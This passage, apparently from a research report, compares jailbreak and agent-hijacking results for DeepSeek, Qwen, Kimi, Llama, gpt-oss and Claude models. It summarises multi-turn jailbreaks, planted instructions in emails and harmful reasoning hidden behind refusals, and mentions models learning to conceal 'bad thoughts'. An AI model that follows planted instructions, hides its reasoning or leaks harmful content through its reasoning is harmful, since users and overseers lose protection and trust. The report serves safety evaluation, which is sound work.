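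Even a consistent gap would not isolate the effect of reasoning, because V3 and R1 also had different amounts and kinds of safety training. *FlagEval Findings Report* (2025) ran a closer test by switching reasoning on and off in a single set of weights, DeepSeek's later V3.1, using 96 jailbreak prompts. The ASR was 34.4% without reasoning and 25.0% with it. The difference is nine prompts, too few to show that reasoning helps, but there is no sign that it hurts. In the same test, the May 2025 update of R1 had an ASR of 39.6%, while the March update of V3 had 66.7%. Microsoft's open-weight reasoning model Phi-4-reasoning-plus failed on two of the 96 prompts.

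Switching reasoning off does not undo the training that produced it, so the V3.1 result can't show how that training changed the weights. But Phi-4-reasoning-plus shows that an open-weight model can have both reasoning and strong refusals. *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025) found that R1 gave ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini, which also suggests that reasoning and strong refusals are compatible. This evidence is weaker because some of o3-mini's resistance may come from filters on OpenAI's servers.

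Reasoning did seem to make R1's failures worse in a way that ASR does not capture. Zhou and colleagues looked at policy-violating requests that both R1 and V3 had answered unsafely, and two automated scorers rated R1's answers as more helpful to the person asking. In the phishing test, R1 averaged 2.89 out of 5 for social engineering skill, compared with 2.17 for V3.

### Harmful content in the reasoning

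R1 shows its reasoning, which can contain harmful content that the final answer leaves out. When Zhou and colleagues graded the two parts separately, the reasoning was less safe on all four tests. On jailbreaks, 33.2% of R1's final answers were safe but only 18.9% of its reasoning. In the main jailbreak test, 26.1% of the answers were safe, so the size of this gap is uncertain. The gap was about 11 percentage points on the code interpreter test and about three on the tests for policy violations and cyberattacks. The distilled Llama model showed the same pattern.

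In the more serious cases, R1 worked through a harmful request in some detail, wrote that it was illegal or unethical, and then refused. In milder cases, its reasoning turned early to a legitimate version of the task and mentioned only general information. In DeepSeek's own HarmBench run, R1 without filters scored 58.0% for safety when graders saw only the answer, but 35.0% when they also saw the reasoning.

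*FlagEval Findings Report* found a smaller problem, recording "risk in reasoning" for 6.7% of R1's responses and detailed answers for 31.9%. The 6.7% probably covers only responses whose final answer gave no such detail. The report recorded no risk in reasoning for V3.1 or Phi-4-reasoning-plus.

A company hosting R1 can hide the model's reasoning from users, but anyone who downloads the weights can read all of it. If the reasoning contains harmful material, a refusal in the final answer does little to keep it from them.

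R1's reasoning also largely determined whether it refused. If the reasoning described a request as unsafe, R1 normally refused. Under jailbreaks, R1 sometimes noted a concern but complied anyway, sometimes adopted the jailbreak's framing, and sometimes did not address safety.

### What distillation did to Llama and Qwen

DeepSeek trained its distilled models only with supervised learning on the 800,000 examples from stage 3. It left out reinforcement learning, including the 400 steps that rewarded harmlessness.

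The distilled Llama 70B shows how that could reduce safety, because DeepSeek started from Meta's instruction-tuned version, which already had safety training. The distilled model did worse than the original on five of the six tests in the table. Zhou and colleagues write that distillation reduced safety in every test, but in their own jailbreak results the distilled model resisted more attacks (25.4%) than the original (17.9%).

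The loss looks smaller in Chinese. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared all six distilled models with the models they came from. The distilled models' accuracy at identifying risky content was 2.17% lower on average, and their scores on two measures of refusal were 1.29% and 4.93% lower.

The other five distilled models started from versions of Qwen and Llama that DeepSeek does not list as instruction-tuned. Qualys tested one of these five, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its high failure rate is weak evidence that DeepSeek's training removed Meta's guardrails, because the starting model probably had few.

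### Does the mixture-of-experts design weaken refusals?

V3 and R1 have a mixture-of-experts (MoE) design. Parts of the network consist of many smaller sub-networks, called experts, and a router selects a few of them for each token. R1 therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, whereas a dense model uses all of its parameters for every token.

Wu, Li and Ni (2025), in *Security Assessment of DeepSeek and GPT Series Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, argued that this design makes DeepSeek's refusals inconsistent, because the router can send a jailbreak to experts that safety training has barely changed. The idea is plausible, but their experiment could not test it. All five DeepSeek models they attacked were distilled models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, built on dense Qwen and Llama models, which have no separate experts. The study also treats GPT-4 as dense,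 although OpenAI has not published its architecture.

DeepSeek's V3, R1 and V3.1 are all mixture-of-experts (MoE) models of the same family, yet their jailbreak results differ widely, so something other than the architecture must explain much of the variation. A dense model can also be vulnerable, as Cisco's attack succeeded 96% of the time against Llama 3.1 405B.

The mixture-of-experts design may still affect how developers should do safety training. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) concentrated the training on the experts that mattered most for safety, in the American model OLMoE and in a Qwen model. Concentrating on about 10% to 15% of the experts in each layer worked best. The models stayed less safe when fewer experts were targeted, but they lost general ability and refused more legitimate requests when the share was much larger. A developer who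 applies a method designed for dense models might therefore get weaker refusals, but the cause would be the training method, which the developer can change.

Experts can also serve as a safeguard. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) describes a method that moves hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. In Qwen3.5, this cut the score on a multiple-choice test of dangerous biology from 83.2% to 32.4%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but the general knowledge score also fell, from 82.4% to 77.2%. An existing method without removable experts lowered the biology score less, to 44.1%, but with no loss of general knowledge. Both methods limit a model's knowledge rather than teach it to refuse.

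### Retraining worked, at a price

Several research groups gave R1-type models the safety training that DeepSeek had largely left out. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) retrained the distilled models. After retraining, the 32-billion-parameter model fully refused 81.0% of unsafe prompts in a test called XSTest, up from 26.5%, and kept its general ability. The Chinese-language study retrained both R1 and the six distilled models, and accuracy at identifying risky content rose by 10.72% on average. Among the distilled models, the share of harmful answers fell from 3.13% to 1.55%, while reasoning ability stayed stable.

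More refusals are not always better. One of the successes that *RealSafe-R1* presents is the retrained model's refusal to answer a question about ways of executing a person. The original model had listed historical and current methods of execution, as any encyclopedia article on capital punishment does.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured how often the distilled Qwen 7B model and two safety-trained versions of it, SafePATH and STAR-1, refused harmless prompts. XSTest includes 250 harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The original model refused 1.6% of them, SafePATH refused 41.2%, and STAR-1 refused 36.4%. Refusing more than a third of such prompts would annoy users, and a developer could reasonably decline to release a model that did so.

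The trade-off need not be that large. In Zhou's tests, o3-mini refused 7.2% of the harmless XSTest prompts and R1 refused 4.0%, counting partial refusals. OpenAI thus achieved much stronger refusals with about three percentage points more over-refusal, although it used a different model and had far more resources than an academic group.

### A choice more than a lack of money

Guo and colleagues estimate that the computing for R1 cost $294,000 on top of the cost of V3-Base. Of this, $202,000 went on R1-Zero, an earlier model trained only by reinforcement learning, $10,000 on creating the supervised examples and $82,000 on R1 itself. Even if the whole $82,000 had gone on the second round of reinforcement learning, its last 400 steps would have cost only about

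$$\$82{,}000\times\frac{400}{1{,}700}\approx \$19{,}000$$

assuming that every step cost the same. The estimate leaves out salaries and the work of labelling data, but computing costs clearly did not prevent DeepSeek from doing more safety training. Nor did the risk of reward hacking, since DeepSeek could have added refusals to the supervised examples in stage 3, where there is no reward to hack.

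DeepSeek's priorities are therefore the most likely explanation. The company put most of its effort into reasoning and trained for harmlessness only briefly, at the end. That doesn't mean anyone at DeepSeek decided to release an unsafe model. The company may have wanted to avoid over-refusal, expected hosts to add filters, or been in a hurry.

A little more training would not necessarily have made R1 secure, because retraining teaches a model to refuse requests like those in its training examples, and attackers can look for requests that are unlike them. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* tested one such case, in which the harmful aim was scattered through a long text and the model had to piece it together. The original Qwen 7B model responded safely to 34.2% of these requests on average. SafePATH and STAR-1 did better but did not refuse reliably.

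Persistent attackers are another problem. Suppose that retraining cut the chance of a successful jailbreak from 50% per attempt to 5%, a tenfold improvement. If Cisco's attack made all 240 of its attempts and they were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be

$$1-0.95^{240}\approx 0.999995$$

and R1 would still have scored 100% in Cisco's chart. To bring that chance below one half, retraining would have to push the success rate per attempt below about 0.3%. The true requirement may be less severe, since real attempts are not independent, but a model can improve a great deal against ordinary misuse and still fail almost every time against an automated attacker.

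## American open models as the yardstick, from Llama to gpt-oss

DeepSeek trained R1 for harmlessness only briefly. Whether that was unusual depends on what other developers of open-weight models did, and American developers made very different choices from one another. When Cisco tested eight open-weight models in 2025, all three Chinese models resisted multi-turn attacks better than Meta's Llama 3.3 but worse than OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b.

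### Llama, Gemma and Phi

Meta gave Llama 2, its open-weight model of July 2023, a good deal of safety training. Its paper describes reinforcement learning with two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety. Llama 2 became known for refusing harmless requests, and when Meta released Llama 3 in April 2024, it said it had substantially reduced these false refusals. Meta also offers Llama Guard, a safety classifier that developers can run alongside Llama.

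By the time it released Llama 3.3 in December 2024, Meta was leaving many safety decisions to the developers who used its models. Chang and colleagues quote its statement that developers are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". A company that downloads Llama and adds no safeguards therefore gets less protection than Meta expects users to have, which may help explain why Llama 3.1 405B did almost as badly as R1 in Cisco's first test. Llama 4, released in April 2025, scored between R1 and OpenAI's closed GPT-5 on Stanford's version of HarmBench.

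Google describes "rigorous safety protocols" for Gemma 3 and rates its risk of misuse as low. Microsoft trained its small Phi-3 models for safety in rounds. In each round, testers looked for harmful answers and developers added training examples to correct them. A later model in the series, Phi-4-reasoning-plus, resisted nearly all the jailbreaks in the FlagEval test.

When Google and Meta released Gemma and Llama 3, they estimated possible harm by reporting how often the models refused unsafe prompts. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that such tests cover only the released model, which a determined attacker can retrain. The objection is sound, but refusal rates still matter for the many people who use a model without retraining it.

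### A 61-point spread within one country

Cisco tested four American models, three Chinese models and France's Mistral Large 2, which had the worst results (an ASR of 21.97% on single prompts and 92.78% on multi-turn attacks). The table lists the other seven from lowest to highest multi-turn ASR.

| Model | Country | Single-prompt ASR | Multi-turn ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | US | 15.33% | 25.86% |
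| gpt-oss-20b | US | 6.35% | 39.66% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | China | 7.42% | 48.36% |
| Phi-4 | US | 6.35% | 54.20% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | China | 18.07% | 79.65% |
| Qwen3-32B | China | 12.70% | 86.18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | US | 16.70% | 87.02% |

Under multi-turn attack, the gap between the safest and least safe models was 61 percentage points among the American models and 38 among the Chinese ones. Whether a Chinese model looks more or less safe can therefore depend on which American model it is compared with. DeepSeek V3.1 was 7 points safer than Llama 3.3 but 40 points less safe than gpt-oss-20b.

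On average, the American models did better, with a multi-turn attack success rate of 52% compared with 71% for the Chinese models. But these averages cover only four American models and three Chinese ones, and the American average rises to 60% without Gemma.

Gemma's result is also hard to interpret. Chang and colleagues attribute it to Google's emphasis on safety, but Gemma did slightly worse than Qwen3-32B on single prompts. At one billion parameters, it is by far the smallest model in the table, and it may have lost track of long conversations before it gave the attacker anything useful. The result is also weak evidence about Google's larger Gemma 3 models.

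Some differences between models don't show up in single-prompt tests. Phi-4 and gpt-oss-20b each failed on 65 of 1,024 single prompts, but Phi-4 did 15 points worse than gpt-oss-20b under multi-turn attack. GLM-4.5-Air failed on 76 of the single prompts, and the difference from the two American models could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.3).

Chang and colleagues attribute the spread to developers' priorities. They note that Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI all wrote about reducing the risk of malicious retraining, while the technical reports from Alibaba and DeepSeek did not acknowledge safety or security. This explanation fits gpt-oss but not Llama, which had almost the same multi-turn ASR as Alibaba's Qwen. A developer's statements about safety seem to be a poor guide to how its model behaves.

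### How OpenAI trained gpt-oss to refuse

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b on 5 August 2025. Both are mixture-of-experts reasoning models like R1, but much smaller, with 117 billion and 21 billion parameters.

According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI first removed harmful material, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data, reusing the filters it had built for GPT-4o. It also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets.

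Halving the biology data seems to have achieved little. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. They trained both models to stop refusing, so that refusals would not affect the scores, and gpt-oss did about as well on biology as its general ability would predict. The comparison is imperfect because the two models were trained separately, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the documents that OpenAI filtered out altogether. The researchers acknowledge that putting those documents back might make gpt-oss more dangerous.

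The refusals came from post-training. OpenAI used deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its developer's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. DeepSeek instead scored R1 for harmlessness in the last 400 steps of training.

OpenAI also taught the models an instruction hierarchy, which determines whose instructions to follow when they conflict. The system message comes first, then instructions from the developer who built the application, then those from the user. OpenAI collected examples of conflicting messages and trained the models to follow the higher-ranked one. A company that runs gpt-oss can therefore write its own rules into the system message and expect the model to follow them even when a user objects.

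DeepSeek's safety scorer rated both R1's reasoning and its answers, whereas OpenAI put no direct training pressure on gpt-oss's reasoning. OpenAI's earlier research had found that models penalised for "bad thoughts" could learn to hide them while still misbehaving. Developers can therefore monitor gpt-oss's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. But the reasoning may contain language that breaks OpenAI's safety policies, so OpenAI tells developers to filter or summarise it before showing it to users.

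### Where gpt-oss falls short of OpenAI's hosted models

OpenAI tested both models with known jailbreaks and with conversations like those its products receive. It also checked whether users could override a system or developer message. The table gives the percentage of safe or correct outcomes for some of these tests, so higher is better.

| Test | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
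| Known jailbreaks, non-violent crime | 97.9 | 96.0 | 98.0 |
| Known jailbreaks, violence | 98.3 | 97.9 | 99.1 |
| Realistic conversations, non-violent wrongdoing | 69.2 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
| Realistic conversations, violent wrongdoing | 81.7 | 74.4 | 84.5 |
| Keeping the system prompt secret | 83.2 | 88.1 | 99.3 |
| Obeying the system message when a user tries to override it | 78.0 | 63.9 | 91.7 |
| Withholding a phrase that the developer has banned | 90.9 | 66.1 | 91.2 |

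The larger gpt-oss model refused about as well as o4-mini. It matched or beat o4-mini in ten of the eleven categories of realistic conversation and did worse only on violent wrongdoing. This suggests that OpenAI did not put less effort into refusals for a model whose weights would be public.

Neither gpt-oss model followed the system message as reliably as o4-mini. The larger one revealed its system prompt in 17% of tests, compared with less than 1% for o4-mini. In another test, the system message forbids the model to say a certain phrase unless the user meets a secret condition, and the user tries to get the phrase anyway. The larger model failed 22% of the time, the smaller one 36% and o4-mini 8%. OpenAI points out that developers may therefore be less able to stop jailbreaks by adding instructions to the system message. This matters because the company hosting an open model is expected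 to add the missing protection. OpenAI says developers can retrain the models to resist the jailbreaks they encounter.

OpenAI's hosted models also have system-level safeguards, which developers using its open models will need to rebuild "in some contexts". After a release, OpenAI cannot add safeguards to downloaded copies or revoke access to them.

High scores on known jailbreaks don't mean that gpt-oss is hard to misuse. OpenAI's figures imply that such jailbreaks worked on the smaller model 2% to 4% of the time, not far from Cisco's 6.35% for single prompts, but Cisco's multi-turn attacks worked 39.66% of the time. OpenAI's results also vary with the type of test. When asked plainly for help with non-violent wrongdoing, the smaller model responded safely 98.3% of the time, compared with 65.6% in the realistic conversations, which usually run over many turns.

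OpenAI's scores can't be compared directly with results for Chinese models because OpenAI used its own policies, conversations and automated graders, and published scores only for its own models.

### Why OpenAI decided to release it

In making its case for release, OpenAI assumed that somebody would remove the refusals. Wallace and colleagues trained a version of gpt-oss-120b to comply with harmful requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero and it kept its general abilities, so the refusals trained into the weights would not stop a capable attacker. The team then tried to make the model as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch.

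OpenAI used the results to judge whether the retrained model reached the "High" level of its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. In biology, "High" means that a model can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. OpenAI also used the results to judge whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already do with open-weight models.

OpenAI's answer to the first question was no. The retrained model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model rated below High, by one point on one of four internal biology tests and did worse on the other three. It scored three percentage points below o3 on professional-level hacking challenges. None of the models could complete a simulated attack on a computer network unaided.

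OpenAI needed Chinese models to answer the second question, so it compared gpt-oss with the May 2025 update of DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking and Moonshot's Kimi K2.

| Biology test | What it measures | Retrained gpt-oss-120b against the Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Tacit knowledge | Practical know-how that is hard to find in print | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | Finding errors in published lab procedures | Slightly ahead of R1 |
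| Gryphon Free Response | Long answers about creating biological threats | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding errors in unpublished lab procedures | Clearly ahead of all three |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance what open-weight models could do. On most of the tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss as released.

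However, the comparison was uneven. The team used jailbreaks to get past the Chinese models' refusals but did not retrain the models or give them the same tools, so it probably underestimated how dangerous they could become. For OpenAI's purpose, this errs on the side of caution, because if an unmodified Kimi K2 can match a retrained gpt-oss, a retrained Kimi K2 should too. But gpt-oss's lead on TroubleshootingBench is less reliable, because the Chinese models might have caught up with the same retraining.

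The timing of two other releases also made it easier for OpenAI to argue that gpt-oss added little beyond existing open models. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, found that the retrained model generally did better than R1, then the strongest open model available for comparison. Alibaba and Moonshot later released Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2, and OpenAI found in its own follow-up tests that both were competitive with the retrained model.

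In hacking, the only comparison was with o3, so the argument about existing open models rests on biology alone.

OpenAI asked SecureBio, the evaluation group METR and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that the reviewers marked as urgent. Companies do not have to invite this much outside scrutiny, but the reviewers assessed the method and did not decide whether to release the model.

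The main weakness of this reasoning is that every developer can use it. If each new model is allowed to be three points more capable than the best one already available, ten releases can add 30 points without any single release looking important. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and recommend considering absolute risk as well. They also expected that even small open models might eventually reach the High level.

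The tests measured what the models could do once they no longer refused, so they do not show whether American guardrails are stronger than Chinese ones. On the Gryphon questions, gpt-oss as released scored zero because it refused to answer. The other models also refused until the testers used jailbreaks and repeated attempts, so the Chinese models had some biological safeguards. OpenAI did not attack its own released model in the same way, so the test cannot show whether its safeguards were stronger than theirs.

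### What a comparison with hosted Claude measures

Many comparisons set a Chinese open-weight model beside Claude or GPT on its developer's servers. Let $a$ be the ASR of the Chinese weights without filters, $b$ that of the American weights without filters, and $c$ that of the same American weights behind their developer's filters. The measured gap is then

$$a-c=(a-b)+(b-c)$$

The first part, $a-b$, is the difference between the refusals the two developers trained into their models. The second, $b-c$, is the effect of the American filters. For a closed model, outsiders can usually measure only $c$, so they can't tell how large either part is. If both sets of weights fail 40% of the time and the American filter stops three-quarters of the failures, the measured failure rates are 40% and 10%, although the weights are equally safe.

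Researchers can measure $b$ directly on American open-weight models, and CAISI included gpt-oss in its autumn 2025 comparison. But Cisco's results show that $b$ varies widely between American models.

Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3 Ultra is a more recent example. Ubicloud's *AI Safety Study for DeepSeek V4, Kimi K2.6, and Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) compared those three models with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The cloud company commissioned the work from Superagent.sh, which accessed each model through an API without adding any filters. The testers first ran standard public benchmarks covering refusals, jailbreaks, injected instructions, data protection and factual accuracy. They then had an AI agent devise new attacks for each model, and in this second round they also counted harmful or secret material in the model's reasoning as a failure.

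| Model | Developer's country | Standard score (higher is safer) | Successful new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US | 95.0 | 6 of 60 (10%) |
| Kimi K2.6 | China | 93.8 | 27 of 64 (42%) |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 93.6 | 31 of 63 (49%) |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | China | 78.9 | 40 of 63 (63%) |

Kimi looks far less safe than one American model, Claude, but about as safe as another, Nemotron. The difference of four successful attacks between Kimi and Nemotron could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.4). The agent chose different attacks for each model, so even the comparison with Nemotron is rough.

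Nemotron's results also depended on whether the testers counted its reasoning or only its final answer. It resisted 99.5% of the standard jailbreak tests, which graded only the final answer. In one of the new attacks, it refused in its answer but worked through the forbidden chemistry in its reasoning, as R1 sometimes did.

Ubicloud suggests that most of Claude's advantage comes from the safeguards around it, though it presents this as an interpretation, not a result. This is possible, since a filter that stopped 80% of Nemotron's failures would cut its failure rate from 49% to 10%, the same as Claude's. The explanation is also convenient for a cloud company, because it implies that customers can make open models much safer by adding filters.

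Claude's weights are still probably better at resisting at least some attacks. The testers did not credit a model when its host blocked a prompt before the model saw it, which should have removed part of the filters' effect. In one test, Claude noted in its reasoning that a document contained planted instructions, then ignored them and warned the user, which looks like trained behaviour rather than a filter. Only Anthropic could run the test that would show how much better the weights are.

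### Newer American releases

Meta released the weights of its most capable model in 2024, when that was Llama 3.1 405B, but it no longer does. On 15 October 2026 it released Muse Spark Open, which it calls the most capable American open-weight model to date (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and, according to PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), is the open version of Muse Spark 1.2. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta wants to keep a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary.

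Competition with China is part of Meta's public case for open models. BNN Bloomberg's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called for lower American barriers to open-weight models in August 2026, as the company released another one. This competition gives Meta a reason to release models quickly, though not necessarily with weak guardrails.

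Meta now assesses its models under its Advanced AI Scaling Framework policy. The abstract of its safety report on Muse Spark, reproduced by PulseAugur, describes evaluations for catastrophic risks. Meta also used the framework to assess the smaller Muse Glimmer for open-weight release, according to Verdict. Muse Glimmer is partly distilled from Muse Spark, but Muse Spark's safety results do not automatically apply to it.

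An assessment of catastrophic risk can show that a model is not dangerous enough to withhold, but it does not measure how often the model refuses ordinary harmful requests. The results for Llama 3.3 are not a reliable guide to how often Muse Spark Open refuses them, because Meta released Llama 3.3 almost two years earlier and may have changed its safety training since.

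## Government and industry comparisons in autumn 2025

On 30 September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with leading American ones. It was the first comprehensive assessment of its kind by any government agency, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). CAISI found that a common jailbreak worked 94% of the time on DeepSeek's most secure model and 8% of the time on American models. In November, Cisco published its test of eight open-weight models, in which the Chinese and American results overlapped heavily.

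The two findings are compatible because CAISI compared DeepSeek with three closed American models and gpt-oss, which has unusually strong guardrails for an open model, whereas Cisco also tested Llama.

### The models CAISI compared

CAISI is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compares three DeepSeek models (R1, its May 2025 update R1-0528, and V3.1) with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. CAISI used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other federal agencies. It also tested how often the models repeated Chinese government narratives.

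Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, reports that CAISI ran the models' weights locally rather than using the developers' APIs. That can be true only of DeepSeek's models and gpt-oss, because OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the weights of the other three American models. If CAISI left the closed models' system-level safeguards on, as it did in its 2026 test of GLM-5.2, filters may have helped those three models but not gpt-oss.

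This makes gpt-oss the only like-for-like comparison in the evaluation. It was also fairly close to DeepSeek's models in ability, judging by scores NIST published later in 2025. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed or questions it answered correctly.

| Test | Subject | gpt-oss | R1-0528 | V3.1 | Opus 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking challenges | 49.5 | 35.5 | 40.0 | 46.9 | 73.5 |
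| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing real software bugs | 42.6 | 44.6 | 54.8 | 66.7 | 63.0 |
| MMLU-Pro | General knowledge | 85.5 | 89.0 | 89.0 | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 71.2 | 81.3 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 86.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | Competition maths | 72.9 | 73.3 | 77.6 | 66.7 | 91.9 |

gpt-oss was better than V3.1 at hacking and worse at the other four subjects. A difference in general ability would therefore not easily explain a large difference in their guardrails.

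### The jailbreak test

CAISI used overtly malicious requests, which according to Ticong covered phishing, malware and other restricted uses. A model that answers one can't have mistaken it for a legitimate request, as it might an ambiguous question about chemistry or network security.

The 94% figure is for R1-0528, which CAISI judged the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. NIST's summary omits the number of requests, but chance cannot plausibly explain the gap. Even with 30 requests per model, as in CAISI's 2026 cyber test, a difference between 28 successes and 2 would have a p-value below $10^{-11}$.

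How CAISI chose the jailbreak matters more. NIST describes it only as "a common jailbreaking technique", so it is unclear whether CAISI used the same one on every model. American developers may have trained their models to resist a well-known jailbreak, and a different one might then have worked much more often. If CAISI instead picked the most effective jailbreak for each model, as it did in 2026, the American models' 8% is a better result than it looks.

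Other tests of the same DeepSeek models produced much lower failure rates. R1-0528 failed on 39.6% of FlagEval's jailbreak prompts, and V3.1 failed on 18.07% of Cisco's single prompts. Cisco averaged its results over many attacks, including weak ones, while CAISI probably reported the result of an attack it knew to be effective. CAISI's 94% is best read as the success rate of someone who has found a good jailbreak, which may not take long when good ones are public.

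Ticong gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The DeepSeek range cannot cover all three DeepSeek models on NIST's measure, because R1-0528's result was 94%. It may come from a different measure or leave out R1-0528. The American range is consistent with NIST's average of 8%.

### How gpt-oss affects the averages

NIST reports one jailbreak rate for the "U.S. reference models" and does not break out gpt-oss. But the average limits how badly gpt-oss can have done. If the 8% is a simple average of the four American models, their rates add up to 32%, and no rate can be below zero. Therefore

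$$r_{\text{gpt-oss}}\le 4\times 8\% = 32\%$$

Even if the three closed models had never failed, gpt-oss's failure rate would have been about 62 percentage points lower than R1-0528's. Ticong's range suggests that gpt-oss's true failure rate was 12% or less, which would make the gap at least 82 points.

This assumes that CAISI included gpt-oss in the average. NIST's wording suggests it did, but if not, the 8% covers only closed American models.

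If gpt-oss was included, the lack of filters cannot explain most of DeepSeek's result, because gpt-oss had none either. The refusals OpenAI trained into the weights must then have resisted this jailbreak much better than DeepSeek's did.

The smaller gpt-oss-20b also did better than V3.1 in Cisco's tests, by about 12 points on single prompts and 40 under multi-turn attack. There is therefore good evidence that DeepSeek's 2025 models had weaker model-level safeguards than gpt-oss, although the size of the gap depends heavily on the attack.

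The evidence does not extend to American open models in general. CAISI did not test Llama, which did worse than V3.1 under Cisco's multi-turn attacks.

### What 12 times as likely means

CAISI also tested whether agents could be hijacked. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* identifies the test framework as AgentDojo, which is public. NIST had described using AgentDojo in an earlier evaluation. The agent works in one of four simulated environments, each with its own tools. CAISI added its own scenarios and attacks to the standard ones.

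In the 2025 evaluation's simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login details. Agents built on R1-0528 were, on average, 12 times as likely to follow the planted instructions as those built on the "U.S. frontier models". NIST used a different phrase for the U.S. models in its jailbreak comparison, so the hijacking average may leave out gpt-oss.

The ratio alone does not show how often anyone's agent was hijacked. It is compatible with very different absolute rates:

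| If the American average was | R1-0528's average was | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | 5.5 points |
| 1% | 12% | 11 points |
| 3% | 36% | 33 points |
| 8.3% | 100% | 91.7 points |

The last row is the limit, because R1-0528 can't have failed more than 100% of the time.

News reports on the evaluation give absolute rates for two tasks that an attacker tried to make the agents perform. Ticong reports that R1 attempted to steal two-factor login codes in 37% of tests, compared with 4% for the American models. V3.1 sent phishing emails in 48% of attempts and the leading American model in none, according to Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns*.

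Neither figure is for R1-0528, but if those tasks were typical, its average was probably below 40%, since it was the most secure of the three. Dividing by 12 would put the American average at about 3% or less. This is a rough estimate from two tasks, and CAISI may have found lower rates on others.

At those rates, the difference matters a great deal for an agent that meets one malicious email. It matters less if the attacker keeps trying. Suppose that each attempt succeeds 3% of the time against one agent and 36% of the time against another, and that attempts are independent. After 20 malicious emails, the chances of at least one success are

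$$1-0.97^{20}\approx 46\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-0.64^{20}\approx 99.99\%$$

The second agent is now only about twice as likely as the first to have been hijacked. Real attempts resemble one another, so the first agent would probably resist them somewhat better than this. Still, a company that let either agent read email from strangers and send messages without further checks would take a serious risk.

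CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that more than 400 participants looking for new attacks made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. At least one attack succeeded against every model. The number of successful attacks varied sharply between models, and the more capable models were not always harder to hijack.

Attacks that worked on the more resistant models often worked on the weaker ones too, but the reverse was not true. A test built from attacks developed against weak models would therefore overstate how resistant strong models are. AgentDojo's standard attacks were already public when CAISI tested DeepSeek, so the American developers could have trained against them. The American hijacking rate may therefore underestimate how often a skilled attacker could succeed, which would make the true ratio smaller than 12.

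In independent tests by Zhou and colleagues earlier in 2025, injected instructions worked on DeepSeek's R1 40% of the time and on OpenAI's o3-mini 15.5% of the time, a ratio of 2.6 compared with CAISI's 12. They worked on Llama 3.3 about 25% of the time. These tests used different attacks and mostly different models, so they don't contradict CAISI's figure. They suggest that DeepSeek's disadvantage was real but that the ratio varies with the attacks and models tested.

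### How Cisco tested eight open models

Cisco tested only open-weight models, which avoided the problem of comparing open models with closed ones. For the single-prompt test, Chang and colleagues sent each model 1,024 prompts drawn at random from Cisco's private collection. The whole study covered 102 kinds of threat, including malicious code, misinformation and attempts to extract data.

The multi-turn test covered 96 malicious aims, each pursued with five strategies, such as role play and gradual escalation. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the attack messages, adapting them to the tested model's answers over five to ten turns on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo then judged whether the attack had succeeded.

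GPT-3.5 Turbo was already an old model in 2025. A stronger attacker would probably have succeeded more often, so the rates may be too low. A weak grader can err in either direction and may have misjudged some models more often than others. Chang and colleagues warn of false positives and false negatives and say that another run might give different results. They also say that the findings are meant partly to highlight the value of professional security products.

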